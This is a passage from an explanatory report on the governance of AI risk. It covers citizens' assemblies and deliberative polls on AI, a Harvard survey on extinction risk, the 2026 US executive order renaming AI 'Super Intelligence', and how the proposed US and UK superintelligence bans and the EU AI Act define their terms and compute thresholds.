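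In October 2025 Stanford also held a deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not generative AI.

During the week of the 2023 Bletchley summit, Britain's People's Panel on AI brought together 11 people chosen by lot. They attended public events alongside the summit and called for help for workers, a continuing national conversation and a global body to govern AI. The British government funded a later dialogue on AI skills (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026, in *AI Skills for Life and Work*).

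The "AI Risk Inquiry" held by Project Save the World, a peace group, dealt with AI risk directly. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that members met weekly for five weeks from late October 2025, after studying at home. The members had volunteered, so their conclusions are those of people already interested in global dangers. Their recommendations included a global assembly with members chosen by lot (Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026)).

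| Exercise | Did organisers raise long-term risks? | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | Indirectly, through the summit | Asked for a global governing body |
| Alignment assembly, Taiwan, 2023 | Indirectly, through a statement on slowing AI | Agreed or disagreed with the statement |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | No | Asked for human control of decisions, without mentioning superintelligence |
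| Stanford poll on Colorado's law, 2025 | No | Discussed work, health care, housing and legal responsibility |
| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | Not in the guiding questions | Weighed uses of agents against safeguards |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | Only in the earlier questionnaire | Asked for limits on autonomous decisions, but only in the preamble |
| AI Risk Inquiry, 2025 | Yes, as the main subject | Asked for a global assembly |

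The Belgian case comes closest to showing what citizens raise unprompted, and they did not raise extinction. This is weak evidence that they would dismiss it, because nobody asked them about it and they met in early 2024, over two years before the Hugging Face attack. No published exercise seems to have asked a group of citizens chosen by lot about superintelligence itself.

### Did participants change their minds?

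The Belgian participants rated the same statements from 1 to 5 before and after the panel. A score of 5 means complete agreement or complete trust.

| Statement or question | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |
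| How far do you trust the European institutions? | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Can citizens drawn by lot develop a vision on complex issues? | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Although the participants trusted AI more, they still asked for sanctions on illegal deepfakes and warned that a few companies' control of AI could endanger democracy. They rated the threat to employment at only 1.5, yet in their message on work they warned of unemployment, lost pay and shrinking funds for social security. One possible explanation is that they had come to believe governments could prevent these harms.

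The Swiss participants also reported viewing AI more favourably at the end, a statistically significant change. Neither the Belgian nor the Swiss organisers report a control group for these changes, so the news or growing familiarity with chatbots could explain part of them. Stanford's poll on Colorado's law had control groups of 273 other Americans and 67 other Coloradans.

There is much less evidence about knowledge. The Belgian report gives scores for attitudes and interest, but none from a test of facts. Trust in AI could rise because people understand it better or because they liked the demonstrations.

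### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions for another 13. Kestin raised several objections, including that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI.

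For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event. They could match the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who came. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

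The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven bands, and the researchers recorded the midpoint of each, so the median could only move from one midpoint to another. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
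|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them. The fall among experts is based on only two people. Average confidence also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but hearing a one-sided case can also make people more confident.

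The 70 per cent figure cannot represent public judgement. The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93 per cent of those surveyed already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70 per cent of American voters and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in earlier surveys. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this self-selection, and that people may feel pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. The audience heard no opposing expert, had no small-group discussion and did not have to weigh a policy against its drawbacks. The estimate also depended on the assumption that companies would meet little resistance, which governments could change.

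People became more worried at Harvard, where they had mainly encountered an argument about extinction risk, and less worried in Belgium, where they had mainly encountered useful applications. The audiences, questions and lengths of time differed too much to prove that the content caused these shifts, but the pattern is a good reason to take the first objection to mini-publics seriously.

### Can the briefing decide the outcome?

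Critics suspect that organisers can get the recommendations they want by choosing the materials. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* warns that citizen juries may simply reaffirm the technology they are examining. The Swiss assembly shows how hard this is to rule out. The EPFL AI Center organised it, and EPFL professor Marcel Salathé gave the introductory lecture. The assembly then proposed lasting funding for AI research, naming EPFL as a possible recipient. The participants may well have reached that view independently, since universities were already the most trusted institutions in the survey beforehand. They also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, although people cannot easily notice what a lecturer has left out.

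Defenders can point out that citizens sometimes criticise those close to the process. A Microsoft employee sat on the Belgian panel's seven-member oversight committee, yet the panel attacked the concentration of power in a few technology companies. Organisers can let participants call their own witnesses, publish all the materials and give critics seats on the oversight committee.

As a stronger safeguard, organisers could run an experiment, randomly assigning participants to groups with different briefings, one beginning with present harms and another with loss of control. If both groups made similar recommendations, the briefings would be unlikely to explain them. If the recommendations differed, politicians would have reason to treat them with caution.

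### Does anyone act on the recommendations?

The Belgian citizens used one of the four messages in their introduction to ask for follow-up, and complained that the media had shown little interest. Very few journalists had accepted invitations. The timing was also poor, because EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act before the panel first met. The Act's contents were therefore largely settled by the time citizens objected that it treated deepfakes as low-risk.

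Landemore makes the same complaint about companies. She says that OpenAI's 2023 programme on democratic input, which she advised, funded 10 teams but never came close to the scale that the company's reach could support. Anthropic wrote a new constitution for its models in January 2026 with a small internal team and some outside experts, although it had earlier run an experiment with the public. In Britain, a petition called for a citizens' assembly on AI whose recommendations the government would have to enact. It had only 85 signatures when it closed in September 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*). A gathering of 99 people at the University of Edinburgh in spring 2026 led to another call for an assembly (University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*).

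Landemore wants governments and companies to commit in advance. She proposes a fast worldwide consultation through AI chatbots, then live online discussions, and finally national assemblies leading to a global one. She admits that the companies would still control the chatbots, which may flatten differences between cultures.

Requiring governments to enact every recommendation would create a different problem, since voters cannot remove a panel of 60 people chosen by lot. A government could instead promise to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date and give reasons for any it rejects. It should also hold the panel before drafting the law.

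### What if the experts disagree?

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe differ so widely that a neutral briefing may seem impossible. Koçak and colleagues traced most disagreement about existential risk to differing views about causes and forecasts. Sixty citizens cannot settle those differences in three weekends, since specialists have failed to do so for years.

*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies are suited to questions about values and acceptable risk, and should leave technical diagnosis to others. Citizens have as much authority as experts to decide how much danger is tolerable, who should have to prove that a system is safe, and what benefits they would give up while waiting.

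Organisers could therefore ask for conditional recommendations. Citizens would vote on each measure three times, assuming in turn that the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. If they wanted compulsory incident reporting in all three cases, the government could adopt it without first settling how likely a catastrophe is. If they supported a ban on superintelligence only at 1 in 10, it would be clear that their support for a ban depended on that estimate.

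### How to present a disputed probability

A fair briefing has to say exactly what each estimate refers to, or comparing them would mislead people. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent was for AI killing everyone within a decade, whereas the Harvard question had no deadline, included disempowerment and assumed little outside interference.

The briefing should also show how far opinions spread. For example, it could say:

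> In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The middle answer was 5 in 100, which means a 95 in 100 chance that it would not happen. The average was about 16 in 100 because some researchers gave much higher figures. These figures are judgements, and some experts think nobody can put a meaningful number on this.

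Stating both the chance that something will happen and the chance that it won't guards against the framing effect that Tversky and Kahneman found when they described the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Reporting both the median and the average of the experts' answers prevents organisers from choosing whichever suits them. A chart of all the answers would be better still, because it would show whether the experts form one broad group or two opposed ones.

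Numbers alone don't explain why people disagree. A researcher who expects a catastrophe and one who does not could each write a page on their reasons and what evidence would change their mind. Each would check the other's page for factual errors but could not rewrite it. The organisers would then describe present harms and the drawbacks of delaying AI in as much detail as extinction.

Finally, organisers can test the briefing before the panel meets. They could ask people with opposing views whether it describes their position fairly, then quiz ordinary readers on what it says. If many readers thought the experts agreed on 5 per cent, the organisers would need to rewrite the passage.

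## What happens when governments rename or define the terms?

Legal definitions usually matter more than names because they determine which companies have to stop, report or pay. A new official name for AI therefore changes little while the legal definition stays the same. In September 2026, the US executive branch began calling all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", the same month members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

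### What the order requires

The White House (2026) published the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* on 29 September, a week after President Trump announced the change of terms at the United Nations. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the full text. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The order also commits the executive branch not to "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting", but does not specify what that would involve.

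The order applies only to the executive branch, and only as far as the law permits. Companies and citizens can go on saying "AI", Acts of Congress keep their wording, and agencies do not have to rewrite earlier regulations, contracts or grants. An order Trump had signed in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), therefore keeps its title.

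For now, "Super Intelligence" means the same thing as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law. Congress wrote that definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which CounselStack dates to 1 January 2021. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. This description fits both a program that recommends films and GPT-6 Astra.

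This makes the new name close to a pure equivalence frame, a different word for the same set of things. But the order justifies the name by citing the abilities of "today's frontier systems", which are a small part of that set.

The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president a proposed legal definition that reflects those abilities. The adviser had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one, and propose any matching changes to other laws. No draft seems to have become public by early December, though the order did not require the adviser to publish one.

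The wording of that definition could change which systems existing laws cover. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout federal law and defined the new term to cover only the most advanced systems, a law that makes agencies list the AI they use might no longer apply to simple scoring software. Such software has caused many of the best-documented present harms. If Congress kept the broad definition, it would need another term for the systems that people fear losing control of.

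### Reasons for the new name, and objections

Trump mainly objects to how the name "artificial intelligence" sounds. He told the General Assembly that "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake" and that "super" was much more accurate, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous early program for playing checkers, had earlier complained that "artificial" made the work seem phoney, as Pamela McCorduck records in her history *Machines Who Think*.

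The more formal reason given in the order is that current technology far exceeds what scientists had in mind when they named the field 70 years ago. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as "ushering in" a new era, and Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'* reports that officials spoke of the technology's "immense opportunity".

News organisations also see a political motive. Hindustan Times links the order to public anger over electricity prices and jobs, and cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The administration's new name may be no more popular than the technology, since over half of the American voters in Bryson Gillette's study opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

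Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, groups the order with Trump's earlier renamings of a gulf and a lake. Those had fewer side effects because the new names weren't already used for other bodies of water. "Superintelligence" already had a meaning, which, according to Common Dreams, Trump apparently didn't know.

Before signing the order, Trump said of superintelligence at the United Nations that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in". He may have meant AI in general, which would make this an ordinary statement of industrial policy, but under the usual definition he was promising to encourage machines that greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, took it in the second sense. He replied the next day that experts were warning that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people", and that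 Trump wanted to encourage it. Because Trump's meaning was unclear, listeners could not tell how far the two men disagreed.

### Could companies have to use the term?

After the November elections, Trump criticised a Fox News host for saying "AI". He said Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, would "soon be making that term mandatory", referring to "super intelligence". Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details, according to *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

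According to Bloomberg, the SEC could use its power to define terms, and tell companies that a similar word would mislead investors. Its staff could issue guidance and question companies whose filings still said "AI". A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule, and the SEC would have to weigh the costs to companies against the benefits. Companies could challenge the requirement in court as compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts.

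A mandatory term would also fit badly with the SEC's job of protecting investors from misleading claims. In March 2024 the SEC charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with exaggerating their use of AI, and they paid a combined $400,000 in penalties. If a retailer had to describe its inventory-forecasting software as "Super Intelligence", it could mislead investors who knew the term's older meaning, even in a filing that complied with the rule.

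Some executives have begun to use the new name though no rule requires them to. Elon Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed a separate "SI" accord on the day of the order. Bloomberg thought it was unclear how far the rest of the industry would follow.

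### When the remit changes too

Governments had renamed their AI institutes and summits before 2026. Unlike the executive order, most of these changes came with a different job.

| Earlier name | Later name | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (Britain) | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Less work on bias, more on crime |
| AI Safety Institute (United States) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | New duties to assess foreign AI and oppose burdensome foreign rules |
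| AI Safety Summit, 2023 | AI Action Summit, 2025, and AI Impact Summit, 2026 | Wider agenda, with more about investment and the benefits of AI |
| Artificial intelligence (US executive branch) | "Super Intelligence", September 2026 | Nothing so far, as the legal definition is the same |

When the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, it said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It wanted staff to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and created a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. The institute continued to study whether AI systems could evade human control, and the House of Lords Library cited its findings a year later. People worried about biased decisions therefore lost more from the change than people worried about loss of control. This is some evidence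 that institutions can drop work on a present harm while continuing work on a severe risk, although the government's stated reason was national security, not the risk of extinction.

The American institute also kept part of its work. Its staff still test models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies. But the Commerce Department also told them to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. Testing companies' products for danger may conflict with defending those companies abroad.

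The summits' agenda changed along with their name. The Paris programme gave prominence to work, innovation and AI in the public interest. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's final declaration, and the British government objected in part that the declaration said too little about national security. Britain wanted more attention to severe risks, even though the loss of "safety" from the title could suggest indifference to them.

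Two governments can give the same talks different names. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. In the American account, both sides had agreed to the term. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Diplomats can work with two names as long as they share an agenda. The risk is that an American official who promises to limit "Super Intelligence" and a Chinese official who promises to limit superintelligence would have made very different promises.

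### What would the American bill ban?

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra. He was the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In a release from Sanders' office, Representative Casar complained that the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate (S. 5493) on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House (H.R. 10538) a day later (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*).

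The sponsors' definition of superintelligence changed considerably in those three weeks. The early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. This is much closer to the usual meaning of AGI. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had just told reporters that he believed his company had reached AGI, so the ban might have applied to a product already on sale.

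By 23 September, the definition required a system to exceed humans "across most domains", according to the sponsors' release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This wording is narrower than before but still broader than Bostrom's, because a system could qualify by being slightly better than people in just over half of all domains. The release does not specify how to count domains or whether to compare the system with an average adult or an expert.

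Under both versions, a system also counts as superintelligence if it could disempower humanity, which includes overthrowing the government. This criterion depends on danger, not general ability, so a system could meet it while being worse than most people at poetry or chemistry.

The pause is a separate measure. Under the House bill, it would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. After that, companies would need government authorisation to develop such models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

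An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), defined superintelligence differently again. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill is aimed at systems that can act on their own for a long time, are at least as good as people at most kinds of thinking, and might alter themselves to escape human control. Outperforming people would not be enough for a system to qualify. The bill would create a testing programme for advanced systems, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket.

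### The British bill and the EU's law

Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill defines superintelligence without comparing machines with human intelligence. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the text published by the campaign group that drafted it, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This text may differ slightly from the version Sobel presented on 8 September 2026.

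This avoids the argument about what counts as a domain, but it moves a long way from the ordinary meaning of the word. A specialised hacking system that could disable police and military networks might qualify, even if it could do nothing else.

Nobody can safely test whether a system would defeat the British army, so the draft also regulates three kinds of precursor:

- *Resources* that developers need, which must include computing power. The government could make large suppliers record who uses it, how much they use and for what purpose.
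- *Skills* that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The draft lists attacking computer networks, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology.
- *Accelerants*, meaning research aims that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names AI systems that carry out AI research with material autonomy.

Developers would have to take precautions against improving the listed skills, and pursuing an accelerant would be a crime. An AI system would not count as acting with material autonomy if a person had approved its goals and methods before each important stage of the research.

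Under the published draft, an individual who intentionally or recklessly developed a superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could face a penalty of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A mistake in the draft shows why exact wording matters. The penalty for ignoring the required precautions refers to a subsection about ministers reviewing their own risk assessment, but the offence is two subsections later.

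ControlAI defined superintelligence differently in an earlier amendment, which would have let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a system counted as a superintelligence only if it could compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight "and upend international stability". Under the later bill, serious damage to one country is enough.

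British ministers have used "superintelligence" more loosely. When Baroness Berger asked in the House of Lords in February 2026 when it would arrive, Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That is a lower standard than greatly exceeding them in virtually all domains. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government declined in September to back Sobel's ban but left open narrower measures on national security.

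The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the most powerful models under the term "systemic risk", and its definitions don't use "AGI" or "superintelligence". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", with a significant effect on the European market because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. A model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve.

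The Act presumes that a model meets this standard once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, based on factors such as its abilities and how many businesses use it. A developer with a designated model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act therefore requires testing and reporting at almost the same threshold at which the American bill would stop development.

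### Which systems would fall under the pause?

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, through an enormous quantity of arithmetic. For most language models, people can estimate the total number of operations by multiplying the parameters by the tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

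6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the American bill's threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold.

The table applies the bill's two measures and the executive order's definition to several systems. For the ban, it uses the definition in the sponsors' release of 23 September.

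| System | Operations in training | Under the pause? | Under the ban? | "Super Intelligence" in the order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film recommendation program | Far below 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-3 (2020) | About 3 × 10^23 | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | About 3 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (2024) | About 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
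| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Almost certainly above 10^25 | Yes | Disputable | Yes |
| A future system that exceeds people in most domains | Any number | Only from 10^25 upwards | Yes | Yes |

The public could keep using GPT-4 and Astra during the pause. As The Standard describes it, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (adapt to a particular task through extra training) a covered system, and companies could not deploy systems they had not yet released. The restriction would also affect people outside the big laboratories, because anyone can download Llama 3.1. On this description, a hospital that had downloaded the largest version could keep using it but could not adapt it to its own records.

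The ban has no computing threshold, so it would cover a superintelligence however little computing power its training used. Astra is the hardest case, because it does much better at research mathematics and unfamiliar games than at everyday office tasks. Whether it "exceeds" humans across most domains would depend on which domains a court counted.

No court would apply the executive order's definition of superintelligence to the bill's ban, because the bill contains its own definition and statutes override executive orders. No legislator has proposed a ban using the order's definition, which would outlaw everything in the table, including film recommendations. But having two definitions would confuse everyday communication. If the bill became law while the order was still in force, officials would have to use "Super Intelligence" for systems they had approved and "superintelligence" for systems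 that were illegal. A pollster who asked Americans about banning "super intelligence" would not know which meaning they had in mind.

### What a legal term has to do

To use a term such as "superintelligence" in a law, legislators need a test for whether a particular system qualifies and a threshold, the test result at which a legal duty begins. The law must also name the party that has to comply and that a court can punish if it doesn't.

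| Law, bill or order | Test | Threshold | Accountable party |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on "Super Intelligence" | Existing legal definition of AI | None | Federal agencies |
| American bill: pause | Count of training operations | 10^25 | Developers and distributors |
| American bill: ban | Comparison with humans, or ability to disempower humanity | Better "across most domains" | Companies and individuals |
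| British bill: ban | Ability to overcome state authorities | Serious damage to security | Companies and individuals, including executives |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Comparison with the most advanced models | Presumed above 10^25 | The company that supplies the model |

The two bans set strict penalties and specify who is liable, but their tests for what counts as a banned system are weak. A prosecutor would have trouble proving that a system could disempower humanity before it had done so. The British draft handles this better than the American summaries, because examiners can measure whether a model has become better at breaking into computer networks. But many harmless improvements, such as making a model better at finding faults in its owner's software, also improve that skill.

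Counting operations is much easier. A developer can calculate the number before training starts, so everyone knows in advance whether the rule applies. Training at this scale is also expensive, so the threshold spares most small companies and universities unless they modify someone else's large model. Governments were already using this method before 2026. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump later revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

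But the number measures how much computation went into training a model, not how dangerous the model is. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model newer than GPT-4, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This is around a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. The pause would therefore cover GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly higher on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge (87.1 per cent against 86.4).

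A system's abilities can also change after training has ended. ARC Prize's two scores for Astra came from the same model with different surrounding software, so the count of training operations was the same for both. A threshold based on that count can miss specialised models, because a model that designs proteins might be dangerous with far less training than a chatbot. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data.

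A fixed number becomes outdated too. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25, a level that only the most advanced model had reached two years earlier. The American bill would let the secretary of the new department adjust the figure every year, and the European Commission can change the one in the AI Act. This makes the threshold more accurate but lets officials make an important political choice. Raising the figure to 10^26 would exempt GPT-4 from the pause without a vote in Congress.

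A computing threshold makes good sense as a first filter. Regulators can use it to choose which models to inspect, then use a test of what each model can do to decide what happens next. The EU's approach is closest to this, because developers can dispute the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can also consider models below the threshold.

### Are the words becoming party labels?

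A term becomes a party marker when people use it to show which side they are on, whatever they think about the issue. "Super Intelligence" could become one. Trump introduced it, promoted it in a post attacking someone who had not used it, and ordered his officials to adopt it. But his target was a host on Fox News, a network popular with conservatives, so even people friendly to his party had not settled on the new name by late 2026.

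The American campaign to ban superintelligence has a clearer party identity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill's sponsors as leading progressives who hoped to make it a priority for a Democratic Congress. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) predicts that AI will be prominent in the 2028 presidential campaign and reports that possible candidates were hurrying to publish plans. Democrats in the AP-NORC poll were also more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast.

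But about half of Republicans thought so too, and there are other signs that the parties are not completely divided. Hawley, a Republican, co-sponsored the 2025 bill that defined superintelligence, and Steve Bannon signed the call to prohibit it. Conservatives in Engagious' dial tests disliked "regulation" but were more receptive to specific rules. Chueri and Törnberg's study of parliamentary speeches suggests that being in opposition also makes politicians more willing to criticise AI, so some of the difference between the American parties may change when the other party wins the presidency.

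In Britain, politicians from different parties have adopted the vocabulary more easily. Sobel, a Labour MP, belongs to a coalition of over 125 parliamentarians who call superintelligence a threat to national security, and MPs from several parties supported the earlier amendment on data centres. The security language may help, because politicians of most parties want to look serious about defence.

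The terms can also make a party's support seem more unified than it is. Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters in the House, demanded that Democrats put a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, objects that these are three separate policies. He adds that voters passed about 33 of some 45 local measures on data centres in November, mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Those votes are a mandate to control data centres, but not necessarily to ban superintelligence.

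Party labels would make a ban harder to pass. The bills introduced in September 2026 lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump could veto a ban. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats will have 259 and 56 seats, so they would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to vote against something their own president has promised to encourage.
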